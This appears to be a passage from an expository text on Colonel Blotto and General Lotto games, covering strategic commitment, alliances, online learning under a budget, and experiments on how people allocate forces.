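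The weaker side never gains from moving first in this way. The rival abandons a battlefield only if matching the weaker side's force there would take many units relative to its value, and in that case the weaker side has committed too many units to it.

Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* that the stronger side sometimes gains by revealing part of its plan. Suppose it has 100 units against 60, and one battlefield is worth 60% of the total value. If it publicly places just over 60 units there, the rival has to give up that battlefield. The stronger side then has 40 units against 60 for the rest, and wins a third of the remaining value on average. This brings its total share to 73.3%, compared with 70% if it keeps its plans secret.

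If the battlefield is worth a share $v$ of the total, this move pays when

$$v+\frac{1-v}{3}>0.7,$$

which means that $v$ must exceed 55%. In the running example, each battlefield is worth only 20%, and the same move would cut the stronger side's average from 3.5 battlefields to 2.33. The required share is never below one half unless the stronger side has more than twice its rival's budget.

The stronger side gains because its rival's replies are restricted. In an ordinary General Lotto game, a side with 60 units could sometimes send 70 to the big battlefield, but after the public commitment it can't send more than 60. If it kept all its usual replies, it could still hold the stronger side to 70%. The result supports a show of force only where the rival has to respond at once with the units it has.

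### When the sides value battlefields differently

A public commitment is more useful when the sides want different things. Suppose the earlier game between Red and Blue had only one harbour, worth 4 points to Red and 1 to Blue, and one hill, worth 1 to Red and 4 to Blue. Each side again has 100 units, and the three General Lotto equilibria give Red 2.74, 3.63 or 4.14 points.

Red can instead start by placing just over 50 units on the harbour. If Blue matches them, it wins 1 point for the harbour and an average of 2 for the hill, where each side has just under 50 units left. If Blue abandons the harbour, it has 100 units against Red's remaining 50 or so and wins just over 3 points from the hill. Blue therefore abandons the harbour, and Red wins about 4.25 points.

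Red can do this even with slightly fewer units than Blue. With 95 units, it can place about 57 on the harbour and win 4.19 points. Paarporn and colleagues find that commitment usually improves on the best equilibrium by no more than about 1%. Its main benefit is protecting a player from a bad equilibrium.

### Diverting a common enemy

A commitment can also send an enemy towards someone else. Suppose a hacker with 100 units attacks two companies that don't cooperate. The first has 80 units defending servers worth 15 points, and the second has 70 units defending servers worth 10. The first company's servers are worth more per defending unit, so the hacker sends about 92 units against them, and the company keeps an average of 6.5 points.

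Now suppose the first company publicly places just under 10 units on a server worth 5 points. The hacker matches them and takes the server. The first company then has slightly more than 70 units protecting its other 10 points, which makes the second company a slightly better target. The hacker sends about 70 of its remaining 90 units against the second company. The first company keeps 8.6 points despite losing the server.

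In general, if the companies have $X_1$ and $X_2$ units, and their servers are worth $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, the first company commits slightly less than

$$X_1-\frac{\phi_1-v}{\phi_2}X_2$$

to a server worth $v$. Chandan and colleagues give conditions under which this pays. They also prove that merely promising to use fewer units never helps.

Most of the benefit in this example comes from having less to attack. If the first company left the 5-point server undefended, it would still keep 8.4 points. The second company does worse in both cases. With the public commitment, its average falls from 9.4 points to 5, and the two companies together keep about 13.6 points instead of 16.

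### Early and late forces

Many defences stay in place after an enemy has seen them. A company might install antivirus software that attackers can study, then deploy other protection less predictably. In *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues model this with two kinds of resource. One side first places early units, which the rival sees. Both sides then send late units at the same time, and the rival has to beat the first side's early and late units combined.

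The best way to place early units is in proportion to the battlefields' values. With 100 units in total against 60 late units on five equal battlefields, the results are:

| Early units | Late units | Battlefields won on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.39 |
| 80 | 20 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 |

A small unpredictable reserve recovers most of what the stronger side loses by revealing its plan. Without a reserve, the stronger side wins only two battlefields, compared with three in the Blotto game. The rival needs slightly more than 60 units to beat 20 units on each of three battlefields. A strict budget rules this out, but a budget that only has to hold on average almost allows it.

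Let $P$ be the number of early units, $R$ the number of late units and $B$ the rival's force. The first side's share of the total value is

$$1-\frac{B}{2R}\left(\frac{R+q}{P+R+q}\right)^2,\qquad q=\sqrt{R(R+2P)},$$

unless $P$ is below $B$ and $R$ is less than $2(B-P)^2/(2B-P)$. In that case the share is $R/(2(B-P))$, as if each early unit simply cancelled one of the rival's.

A side that uses only early units needs at least twice as many to do as well as it would with only late ones. Against 60 units, for example, 200 early units do as well as 100 late ones. The ratio is higher for a weak side, because early units used alone achieve nothing until they outnumber the rival's whole force.

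Early units can still be worth buying if they are cheap. Chandan, Paarporn and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic investments in multi-stage General Lotto games*, give an example in which an early unit costs 0.423 times as much as a late one. If the rival has 60 units, and the first side has enough money for 80 late units, its options include:

| Purchase | Share of total value won |
|---|---|
| 80 late units | 62.5% |
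| 189 early units | 68.3% |
| 139 early and 21 late units | 75% |

The last row is the best possible mix. If a late unit costs 1 and an early unit costs $c$, a side with money $M$ should buy early units only if $c$ is below both 1 and $M/B$. It should then spend a fraction

$$\frac{2(1-c)}{2-c}$$

of its money on them. It always keeps something for late units, however cheap the early ones are. A side that could afford only 60 late units against 100 should buy early units only if they cost less than 0.6 each.

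The calculation changes if the rival can answer with early units of its own. Paarporn and colleagues solve this case for a single battlefield. In their example, the side that moves first has a budget of 50 and pays 0.2 for each early unit, so it can buy at most 250. The rival pays 0.5 for each, so it needs a budget of 125 to match that. If it has slightly less, it wins about half the time. If it has slightly more, it can outnumber any early force the first side buys. The first side then does best to save its whole budget for late units, and the rival wins about 85% of the time.

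### Sharing forces with an ally

The two companies attacked by the hacker couldn't cooperate. In *A Three-Stage Colonel Blotto Game with Applications to Cyber-Physical Security*, Gupta, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) study two players who can help each other against a common enemy:

1. Each player may add battlefields, at a cost that rises with the square of the number added.
2. Either player may give units to the other. The enemy sees the transfer and divides its force between the two players.
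3. The enemy fights a separate Blotto game against each player.

A coalition forms if one player gives units to the other, which requires that neither loses by it. Suppose each player has 200 battlefields worth 1 point each, and the enemy has 15 units. Adding battlefields is too expensive to be worthwhile. If the players start with 20 and 5 units, the richer one should give away about 5.2:

| | Without the transfer | With the transfer |
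|---|---|---|
| Richer player's units | 20 | 14.8 |
| Poorer player's units | 5 | 10.2 |
| Enemy units sent against the richer player | 5 | 2.7 |
| Enemy units sent against the poorer player | 10 | 12.3 |
| Battlefields the richer player wins | 175 | 181.7 |
| Battlefields the poorer player wins | 50 | 83.3 |

The richer player gains because the enemy moves some of its force to the other front, where resistance is now stronger. This works only if the enemy sees the transfer. If the enemy still sent 5 units against the richer player, that player would win only 166 battlefields and would have done better to keep its units.

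Whether a coalition forms depends on the enemy's strength. When both fronts have the same total value, there are three cases:

- If the enemy outnumbers only the poorer player, as in the example, the richer player gives units when $(R+S)/(2E)>\sqrt{S/R}$. Here $R$, $S$ and $E$ are the forces of the richer player, the poorer player and the enemy.
- If the enemy sends a larger force to each front than the player there has, the richer player gives units only if it has more than about 5.8 times as many as the poorer one. The printed condition for this case omits a square root, but the paper's formula for the best transfer gives this figure.
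- If the enemy has fewer units than either player, it attacks only the front with more value per defending unit. The other player can give away some units at no cost, as long as its own front doesn't become the better target.

In the third case the donor gains nothing, so giving nothing is also an equilibrium. When the fronts differ in value, the donor may have fewer units than the recipient. For example, one player might have 6 units to protect 8 battlefields worth 2 points each, while another has 7 units to protect 20 battlefields worth 1 point each. If the enemy has 2 units, it attacks the second player, and the first can safely give the second up to 0.22 units.

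A player who isn't under attack also has a reason to add battlefields, because that player keeps the full value of each one added. Gupta and colleagues solve the game only for certain ranges of budgets and costs, so these results don't show how often coalitions would form in practice.

### Leading under the lottery rule

Under the lottery rule, a side that moves first never does worse than it would with simultaneous moves. It can always announce its equilibrium plan for simultaneous play, and the follower's only best reply is its own equilibrium plan. If both sides value the battlefields in the same proportions, as in the running example, moving first gives the leader no advantage.

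Liu and colleagues give an example with different values. The leader values two battlefields at 1 and 5, while the follower values them at 1 and 0.5. With 100 units for the follower, the payoffs are:

| Leader's units | Leader, simultaneous moves | Leader, moving first | Follower, simultaneous moves | Follower, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.46 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| 200 | 4.89 | 4.92 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

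The leader with 50 units uses the first battlefield as a decoy. It sends 13.6 units there instead of 2.5, and the follower responds by shifting about 22 units away from the battlefield the leader wants most.

With 200 units, the leader does the opposite, sending 54 units to the first battlefield instead of 67 and the rest to its favourite. This leaves the follower a larger share of the battlefield it prefers, so both sides gain. The follower gains more, so a rich side's offer to move first isn't necessarily a threat. Moving first makes no difference at one budget between these two.

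If the leader has $A$ units and the follower has $B$, moving first can multiply the leader's payoff by at most $(A+B)/A$, so a leader with far more units than the follower can gain little. For a leader with far fewer units, the gain has no fixed limit, though large gains require strange preferences. Suppose a leader with 1 unit faces a follower with 100 and cares almost entirely about one battlefield. With simultaneous moves, the leader wins that battlefield about 1% of the time. If it moves first and places half a unit on another battlefield that the follower values 41,000 times as highly, the follower sends everything there and the leader wins its favourite for certain.

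### Learning from repeated play

The models so far assume that each side knows the other's budget and values. A player who meets the same opponent many times can learn from the results instead. Leon and Etesami (2021), in *Online Learning in Budget-Constrained Dynamic Colonel Blotto Games*, study a learner whose single budget must cover a fixed number of rounds. The setting resembles the earlier contests with a series of battles, except that every round is a complete Blotto game in which forces are allocated in whole units.

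The opponent draws its allocation from the same probability distribution in every round, which the learner doesn't know. After each round, the learner sees only its total payoff, not which battlefields it won. It may also have to learn what the battlefields are worth.

The usual measure of success is regret, the difference between what the best fixed plan in hindsight would have earned and what the learner actually earned. Here the fixed plan may be a mixed strategy, and it has to meet the same total budget. If $r_t$ is the learner's payoff in round $t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

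$$R(T)=\mathrm{OPT}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t,$$

where OPT is the expected total from the best plan for someone who knew the opponent's distribution. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

The algorithm has to decide how much to spend in each round and how to divide it. It makes both decisions together by choosing a route through a network like the one used earlier to compute equilibria. Extra routes allow it to spend less than the maximum for a round and save the rest. With up to 20 units for ten battlefields, the network has 2,121 connections, compared with about 30 million possible allocations. Each round has four steps:

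1. The algorithm draws a route at random, favouring connections that have scored well. It sometimes explores by drawing from a separate, fixed distribution.
2. It observes the total payoff $r$ and uses it to estimate how much each connection contributed.
3. A second learning rule decides whether to score the round by its payoff alone or by $r+1-wT/B$, where $w$ is the number of units used and $B$ is the total budget.
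4. The algorithm uses the chosen score to update the connections' weights.

The second learning rule keeps the first from spending too fast by shifting towards whichever is lower, the ordinary payoff $r$ or the budget-adjusted score. Suppose the budget allows an average of 2 units per round. The adjusted score is then $r-1$ for a round that uses 4 units and $r+1$ for a round that uses none. Heavy spending therefore shifts the second rule towards the adjusted score, which penalises spending. When the learner spends less than average, the ordinary payoff is lower, so the second rule stops penalising spending.

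Leon and Etesami prove that, with $n$ battlefields, regret is at most on the order of

$$T^{1/6}\sqrt{\frac{nB}{\lambda^*}\ln\frac{T}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-O(\delta T)$. The user can choose a small $\delta$ to make failure unlikely. The number $\lambda^*$ measures how well exploration distinguishes the connections, and a low value makes learning slower. If the total budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. Average regret per round then falls as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

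In one simulation, the opponent sends 2 units to every battlefield except one, which it always leaves empty. The learner has an average of 1 unit per round, so its best plan is to send that unit to the empty battlefield every time. The algorithm has to find that battlefield before it spends too much of its budget elsewhere. Its regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, both in this test and against two opponents with forces equal to its own.

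### When the opponent adapts

The bound doesn't cover an opponent who watches the learner and reacts. In the simulation, such an opponent could wait until the learner had found the empty battlefield, then defend it and leave a different one empty. The learner's past results would then favor the wrong battlefield. The opponent could repeat the switch each time the learner found the empty one.

A learner can have low regret and still do badly, because regret compares its results with those of the best fixed plan, which may itself do badly. If the opponent leaves each of four battlefields empty equally often, a plan that always sends one unit to the same battlefield wins only a quarter of the time, and a learner that matches it has no regret. The comparison also ignores how an adaptive opponent would have responded to a different plan.

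A shared budget creates a further problem because the learner has to decide how much to save before it knows what later rounds will be like. Suppose it has 100 units for 100 rounds, each with one battlefield worth 1 point. Winning takes 2 units in each of the first 50 rounds. In the last 50, it takes either 1 unit or more than the learner has.

A player who knew that the later rounds would take few units to win could score 75 points in total. One who knew that they would be unwinnable would spend everything early and score 50. A learner who doesn't know which case holds can do no better than spend 75 units in the first half, which leaves it 12.5 points short in either case. Doubling both the number of rounds and the budget doubles the shortfall, so more experience of the first half doesn't help.

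Leon and Etesami leave the game between two strategic players for future work. A player who knows both budgets for a round can still protect itself against an adaptive opponent by drawing a new allocation from an equilibrium mixed strategy. But this player may win less than a learner could against an opponent with a fixed weakness.

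## How people play in experiments

Experiments show whether real players have habits that an opponent could exploit. Researchers can compare play with the theory's predictions by measuring how much players send to each battlefield, how often they abandon one, how predictable they are from round to round, and how much they win.

Pooled results can look random even if nobody randomises. In the earlier game with two mountain passes, if half the defenders always went north and half always went south, the totals would look as if each defender had tossed a coin. Researchers could tell the difference only by observing the same person's choices over repeated rounds.

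Winnings can also be misleading, because their average can match the theory even when people don't play the equilibrium strategy. If the side with 100 units plays its equilibrium strategy, the side with 60 wins 1.5 battlefields on average with any allocation that uses all its units and sends no more than 40 to any one battlefield, even if it repeats the same allocation every time. If two sides with equal forces split ties, their winnings average half the total however badly they play.

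### A tournament with 6,533 players

*Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments, a web tournament played by 4,605 students from game theory courses in 25 countries and, as a separate group, 1,928 readers of the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist*. Each player submitted a single allocation of 120 troops across six battlefields, which was matched against the allocations of everyone else in their tournament. A tied battlefield counted as lost for both sides. The students competed within their classes, but Arad and Rubinstein also scored them all against one another. The only prize was public recognition for the top three.

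The same allocation, 2-31-31-31-23-2, came first in both groups. It won an average of 3.83 battlefields against the students and 3.77 against the newspaper readers. Its success is easy to understand from how it does against some of the students' most popular choices:

| Popular allocation | Share of students | Its average score | Battlefields the winner takes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-20-20-20-20-20 | 11.4% | 2.33 | 4 |
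| 30-30-30-30-0-0 | 4.4% | 2.87 | 5 |
| 0-0-30-30-30-30 | 3.4% | 2.97 | 4 |
| 120-0-0-0-0-0 | 1.9% | 0.98 | 5 |
| 21-21-21-21-21-15 | 1.5% | 3.19 | 4 |
| 40-40-40-0-0-0 | 1.2% | 2.76 | 3 |

The *Calcalist* winner explained afterwards that many people would leave one troop or none on some battlefields, so two troops could win there. The winner expected others to put 30 troops on each of four battlefields, so 31 would beat them. The winner put the two weak positions at the ends because other people seemed likely to neglect the ends too.

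All 30 leading allocations in the two groups put one, two or three troops on exactly two battlefields. Arad and Rubinstein describe a smaller tournament in 1990 that had a similar winner. Players divided 100 troops among ten battlefields, and the winning allocation alternated between 17 and 3 troops.

### Choosing one feature at a time

A player can divide 120 troops among six battlefields in about 235 million ways, too many to compare. Arad and Rubinstein propose that people decide on a few features of their allocation separately, then look for an allocation that has them all. For some features, players start from an obvious choice, think of a reply to it, and may then think of a reply to that reply.

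The first feature is the number of battlefields that get more than 20 troops. An even split reinforces none. Sending 24 troops to each of five battlefields beats it five times, and sending 30 to each of four beats that new plan four times. After this the chain becomes less clear, because reinforcing only three battlefields gives up too much against players who are still using the earlier plans. The students' results were:

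| Battlefields with more than 20 troops | Share of students | Average score | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.24 | 113 seconds |
| 5 | 8% | 3.15 | 182 seconds |
| 4 | 26% | 3.08 | 192 seconds |
| 3 | 22% | 2.95 | 189 seconds |
| 2 | 19% | 2.59 | 163 seconds |
| 1 | 12% | 1.73 | 149 seconds |

The second feature is the last digit of each commitment. Among the students, 62% of commitments ended in 0, so one extra troop was often enough to win. Another 10% ended in 1, and 3% in 2. Students who used a last digit of 1 or 2 took a median of 214 seconds, compared with 137 for those who used only multiples of ten.

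Third, players sent more forces to the middle battlefields than to the ends. The students left the last battlefield empty 22% of the time, but the two in the middle only 11% of the time. Arad and Rubinstein found no clear chain of replies here, in which each choice responds to the one before, since a player who expects others to send large forces to the middle might either send more or avoid it.

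They looked for further evidence in another game, which the newspaper readers had played first. Two players each request between 91 and 100 shekels and receive the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 100 shekels. The obvious request is 100, the best reply to 100 is 99, the best reply to 99 is 98, and so on. About 55% of readers who reinforced four or five battlefields requested 97 to 99 shekels, compared with 35% of those who reinforced none.

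This supports the idea that players used the same kind of reasoning in both games, though some readers may have thought harder about everything. The researchers acknowledge that their account is also flexible, because they choose which features to examine and where each chain starts. In 2019, Arad and Rubinstein developed the idea into a formal equilibrium concept, in which no player wants to change any single characteristic of their strategy.

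### How the tie rule changes the equilibrium

Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski found equilibria for the tournament's game, in which ties count as losses. In one, each player picks a whole number $x$ from 0 to 40, with every number equally likely, groups the battlefields into three pairs, and sends $x$ troops to one battlefield in each pair and $40-x$ to the other.

A battlefield then receives each number from 0 to 40 with probability 1/41. An opponent has a 1/41 chance of a tie whichever amount in this range they send, so the tie rule doesn't favor any amount over another. It only lowers each player's average winnings to $120/41$, or about 2.93 battlefields, compared with 3 if ties split the value.

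Other equilibria depend on the tie rule. When ties split the value, it is an equilibrium for both players to use only even numbers, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 40 equally likely on each battlefield. If ties count as losses, a player facing this strategy can switch to odd numbers and raise their average from 2.86 wins to 3. But if one player uses odd numbers and the other even, they never tie, both win three battlefields on average, and neither can gain by changing. The game therefore has equilibria with different payoffs, and the players have no obvious way to agree on who should use odd numbers.

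Equilibrium theory rules out few allocations. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that every allocation with at most 40 troops on each battlefield belongs to some equilibrium strategy. Allocations that use only one or two battlefields never do, so the players who put all 120 troops on one battlefield made a clear mistake. It is unknown whether an allocation such as 60-30-30-0-0-0 can be part of an equilibrium.

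The tournament as a whole was still far from equilibrium. In equilibrium, all the allocations that players use should score equally well against the field, but the scores ranged from about 1 to 3.83.

To get a more specific prediction, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski simulated two players learning over 50 million rounds. In each round, a player chose the best reply to everything the other had done so far. They ignored the order of the battlefields, which cut the number of choices from about 235 million to 436,140.

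The players ended up with a mixture of 11,008 lists of numbers. The most common was the even split, which was also the most popular choice in the tournament. Next to it in the table are the ranks of some other popular choices:

| Troops, in any order | Rank in simulated learning |
|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1 |
| 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 0 | 8 |
| 40, 40, 40, 0, 0, 0 | 12 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 0, 0 | 19 |
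| 21, 21, 21, 21, 21, 15 | 30 |
| 31, 31, 31, 23, 2, 2 (tournament winner) | 272 |

The match is striking for a simulation that used no data from the tournament. But it covers only the ranks of a handful of lists, not their frequencies. The tournament players also played only once, so they had no chance to learn. Because the simulation left out order, it can't explain why people favoured the middle.

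### Unequal forces in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments let players gain experience and give one side a larger budget. In *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, Avrahami and Kareev (2009) tested whether 144 people understood when a weaker player should give up some battlefields. After both players had allocated their troops, the experimenters picked one battlefield from each player at random and compared the number of troops on them. This is Hart's Colonel Lotto game, in which the order of the battlefields doesn't matter, so a preference for the middle or the ends can't affect the result.

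Avrahami and Kareev concluded that both weak and strong players took account of their relative strength. The players were less successful at varying the number of troops they sent to each battlefield. In one condition with equal forces, each player had 24 troops for eight battlefields. In theory, every number from 0 to 6 should be about equally common, but players nearly always sent between 2 and 4, according to Arad and Rubinstein's summary. In the first round, a quarter of them sent 3 troops to every battlefield. An opponent who expected that could send 4 troops to six battlefields and win three times out of four.

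Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, used the same ratio of forces as the running example. One player had 200 tokens and the other 120, and they divided them among eight boxes. Each of the 128 students played 15 rounds under the highest-bid rule and 15 under the lottery rule, always in the same role. The stronger side won ties. The average share of boxes won was close to the theory under both rules:

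| | Highest bid, theory | Highest bid, observed | Lottery, theory | Lottery, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side | 70% | 71% | 62.5% | 64% |
| Weaker side | 30% | 29% | 37.5% | 36% |

Under the highest-bid rule, the stronger side should choose its commitment to each box at random, with all amounts from 0 to 50 tokens equally likely, and the weaker side should leave each box empty 40% of the time. The students' pooled choices broadly fit this pattern. Only 0.5% of commitments were above 50 tokens, and weaker players often left boxes empty while stronger ones usually covered them all. However, very small and moderately large commitments were both more common than predicted.

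Under the lottery rule, the best plan is 25 tokens per box for the stronger side and 15 for the weaker. Fewer than half of the choices matched these numbers exactly, even in the last five rounds, although the variation shrank with experience. Players may have found the best plan hard to learn because luck can make a good allocation lose or a bad one win. Mistakes also have little effect on winnings under this rule. If the stronger side sends 33 tokens to half the boxes and 17 to the other half, its average share against an even split falls only from 62.5% to 60.9%. The close match in winnings is therefore weak evidence that players had found the best plan.

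The fixed budget also helped, because it kept Chowdhury and colleagues' players from spending more in total than the theory predicts. In most contest experiments, people can keep the money they don't spend, and they usually spend too much, as some lobbies did in the vote-buying experiment.

Position mattered here too, but differently than in the tournament. The boxes were in a row, and players favoured the first four. Under the highest-bid rule, the stronger side sent an average of 26.1 tokens to each of the first four boxes and 23.9 to each of the last four. Reading from left to right didn't seem to explain this, since players' native writing direction made no significant difference. A simpler possible explanation is that the cursor started in the first box every round.

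### Changing opponents and fixed opponents

Players in half of Chowdhury and colleagues' sessions met a randomly chosen opponent each round, while the rest faced the same opponent throughout. The table shows how often players under the highest-bid rule sent a box the same number of tokens as in the round before. The last column shows how often this would happen if players drew a new equilibrium allocation each round, in steps of half a token.

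| | Changing opponents | Same opponent | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side | 52% | 18% | about 1% |
| Weaker side | 36% | 24% | about 16% |

In theory, the weaker side should often repeat itself, because it abandons a given box 40% of the time and so does this twice in a row 16% of the time. Weaker players were therefore fairly close to the theory when they faced a fixed opponent, but stronger players still repeated themselves far too often.

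Players whose opponents kept changing also tended to send more tokens to a box they had just won. Chowdhury and colleagues call this the "hot box" effect. It appeared only under the highest-bid rule, where a win results directly from the player's own choice, and it disappeared when the opponent stayed the same.

These habits did little harm against a stranger who hadn't seen the earlier rounds. Against a fixed opponent, players who varied how much they committed to a box from round to round earned more, up to a point. People may therefore have repeated themselves because they had little reason not to, rather than because they couldn't be unpredictable.

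### Younger and older players

*Age-related differences in strategic competition* (Horn, Avrahami and colleagues, 2021) compared adults aged 19 to 35 with adults aged 65 to 81. In two studies with 120 people each, players divided 48 or 96 points among four fields. A computer then picked one field at random, and the player with more points there won €0.20. Everyone played 25 rounds with each budget.

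A player with 48 points against an opponent's 96 should leave half the fields empty and win a quarter of the rounds. Players of all ages abandoned more fields when they had 48 points against 96 than when both sides had 48, so they were responding to their relative strength and not just to how many points they had.

In the first study, everyone played against people of a similar age. Weaker younger players left slightly less than half the fields empty, and weaker older players left considerably fewer. The weaker older players still won 25% of their rounds, exactly as predicted. Stronger older players left more fields empty than stronger younger players did, so mistakes on the two sides may have cancelled out.

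The second study put younger and older players against each other, which made the difference in skill visible:

| Budgets | Younger players' wins | Older players' wins |
|---|---|---|
| 48 each | 56% | 44% |
| 96 each | 52% | 48% |
| 48 against an opponent's 96 | 26% | 22% |
| 96 against an opponent's 48 | 78% | 74% |

The difference when both sides had 96 points was too small to rule out chance. Age and its interactions explained only about 3% of the variation in how many fields players left empty, while budgets and opponents' strength explained about 30%. People with higher scores on numeracy and reasoning tests tended to allocate better in the unequal games. This fits the idea that declining mental abilities make the game harder, but the study compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they aged.

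The way the game is described can also affect how people play. In *Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions*, Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues (2014) studied unequal players in a game where only one field counted, and some fields were more likely than others to be that one. Horn and colleagues report that different descriptions of the game changed how students in that study allocated their resources, but not how often they won.

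### Defending against repeated attacks

In Cary Deck and Roman Sheremeta's 2012 experiment, players fought a series of battles one after another. The defender had to win every battle, while the attacker needed to win only one. In theory, the defender should fight equally hard in every battle if the prize is large enough and the battles are few, and otherwise give up immediately. The attacker's effort should decline from one battle to the next.

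As predicted, defenders succeeded more often when the prize was larger and there were fewer battles. But they chose to fight more often than they should have, both sides spent too much, and both fought harder as the end approached. The results don't test the even-split theorem for best-of-$N$ contests, because these players paid for their effort instead of dividing a fixed budget, and a single loss defeated the defender.

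### When to depart from equilibrium

The web tournament shows how much a player can gain by predicting the field. Suppose a player uses the equilibrium strategy described earlier, with every number from 0 to 40 equally likely on each battlefield. An opponent who sends $s_k\le 40$ troops to battlefield $k$ loses it with probability $(40-s_k)/41$. The player's average number of wins is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{40-s_k}{41}=\frac{240-120}{41}\approx 2.93.$$

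An opponent who sends more than 40 troops to one place only raises this average. So the player is guaranteed at least 2.93 wins on average, even if everyone knows the strategy.

The winning allocation did much better against the actual players, but it is easy to beat. Someone who expects 2-31-31-31-23-2 can reply with 3-32-32-26-24-3, which wins every battlefield except the fourth.

| Opponents | Equilibrium strategy | 2-31-31-31-23-2 |
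|---|---|---|
| Students in the tournament | at least 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Newspaper readers | at least 2.93 | 3.77 |
| Someone who knows the player's strategy | at least 2.93 | 1 |

A player who correctly predicts the students' play can gain as much as 0.9 battlefields per opponent, but loses 1.93 to an opponent who predicts the player's own allocation. The winning allocation beats the guarantee if fewer than about 32% of opponents use the perfect reply to it and the rest play like the students.

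Players in the tournament had no chance to detect it, since each chose only once, without knowing the others' choices. The prize also gave them a reason to take risks. A score of about 3 was safe but well below the leading scores, so a player who wanted to finish in the top three had to act on a guess about how others would behave.

A bet like this is safest when the player has evidence about similar opponents. Seven of the students' ten best allocations were also in the newspaper readers' top ten, ignoring the order of the numbers. Someone with the students' data could have planned for the readers by counting how often each number of troops appeared on each battlefield, then using the dynamic program described earlier to find the best reply. The best possible reply to the student data is the allocation that won.

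A player who keeps facing the same opponent under the highest-bid rule is safer with an equilibrium strategy. Drawing each allocation with dice or a computer helps, because the laboratory results suggest that people repeat themselves too often when they try to randomise in their heads.
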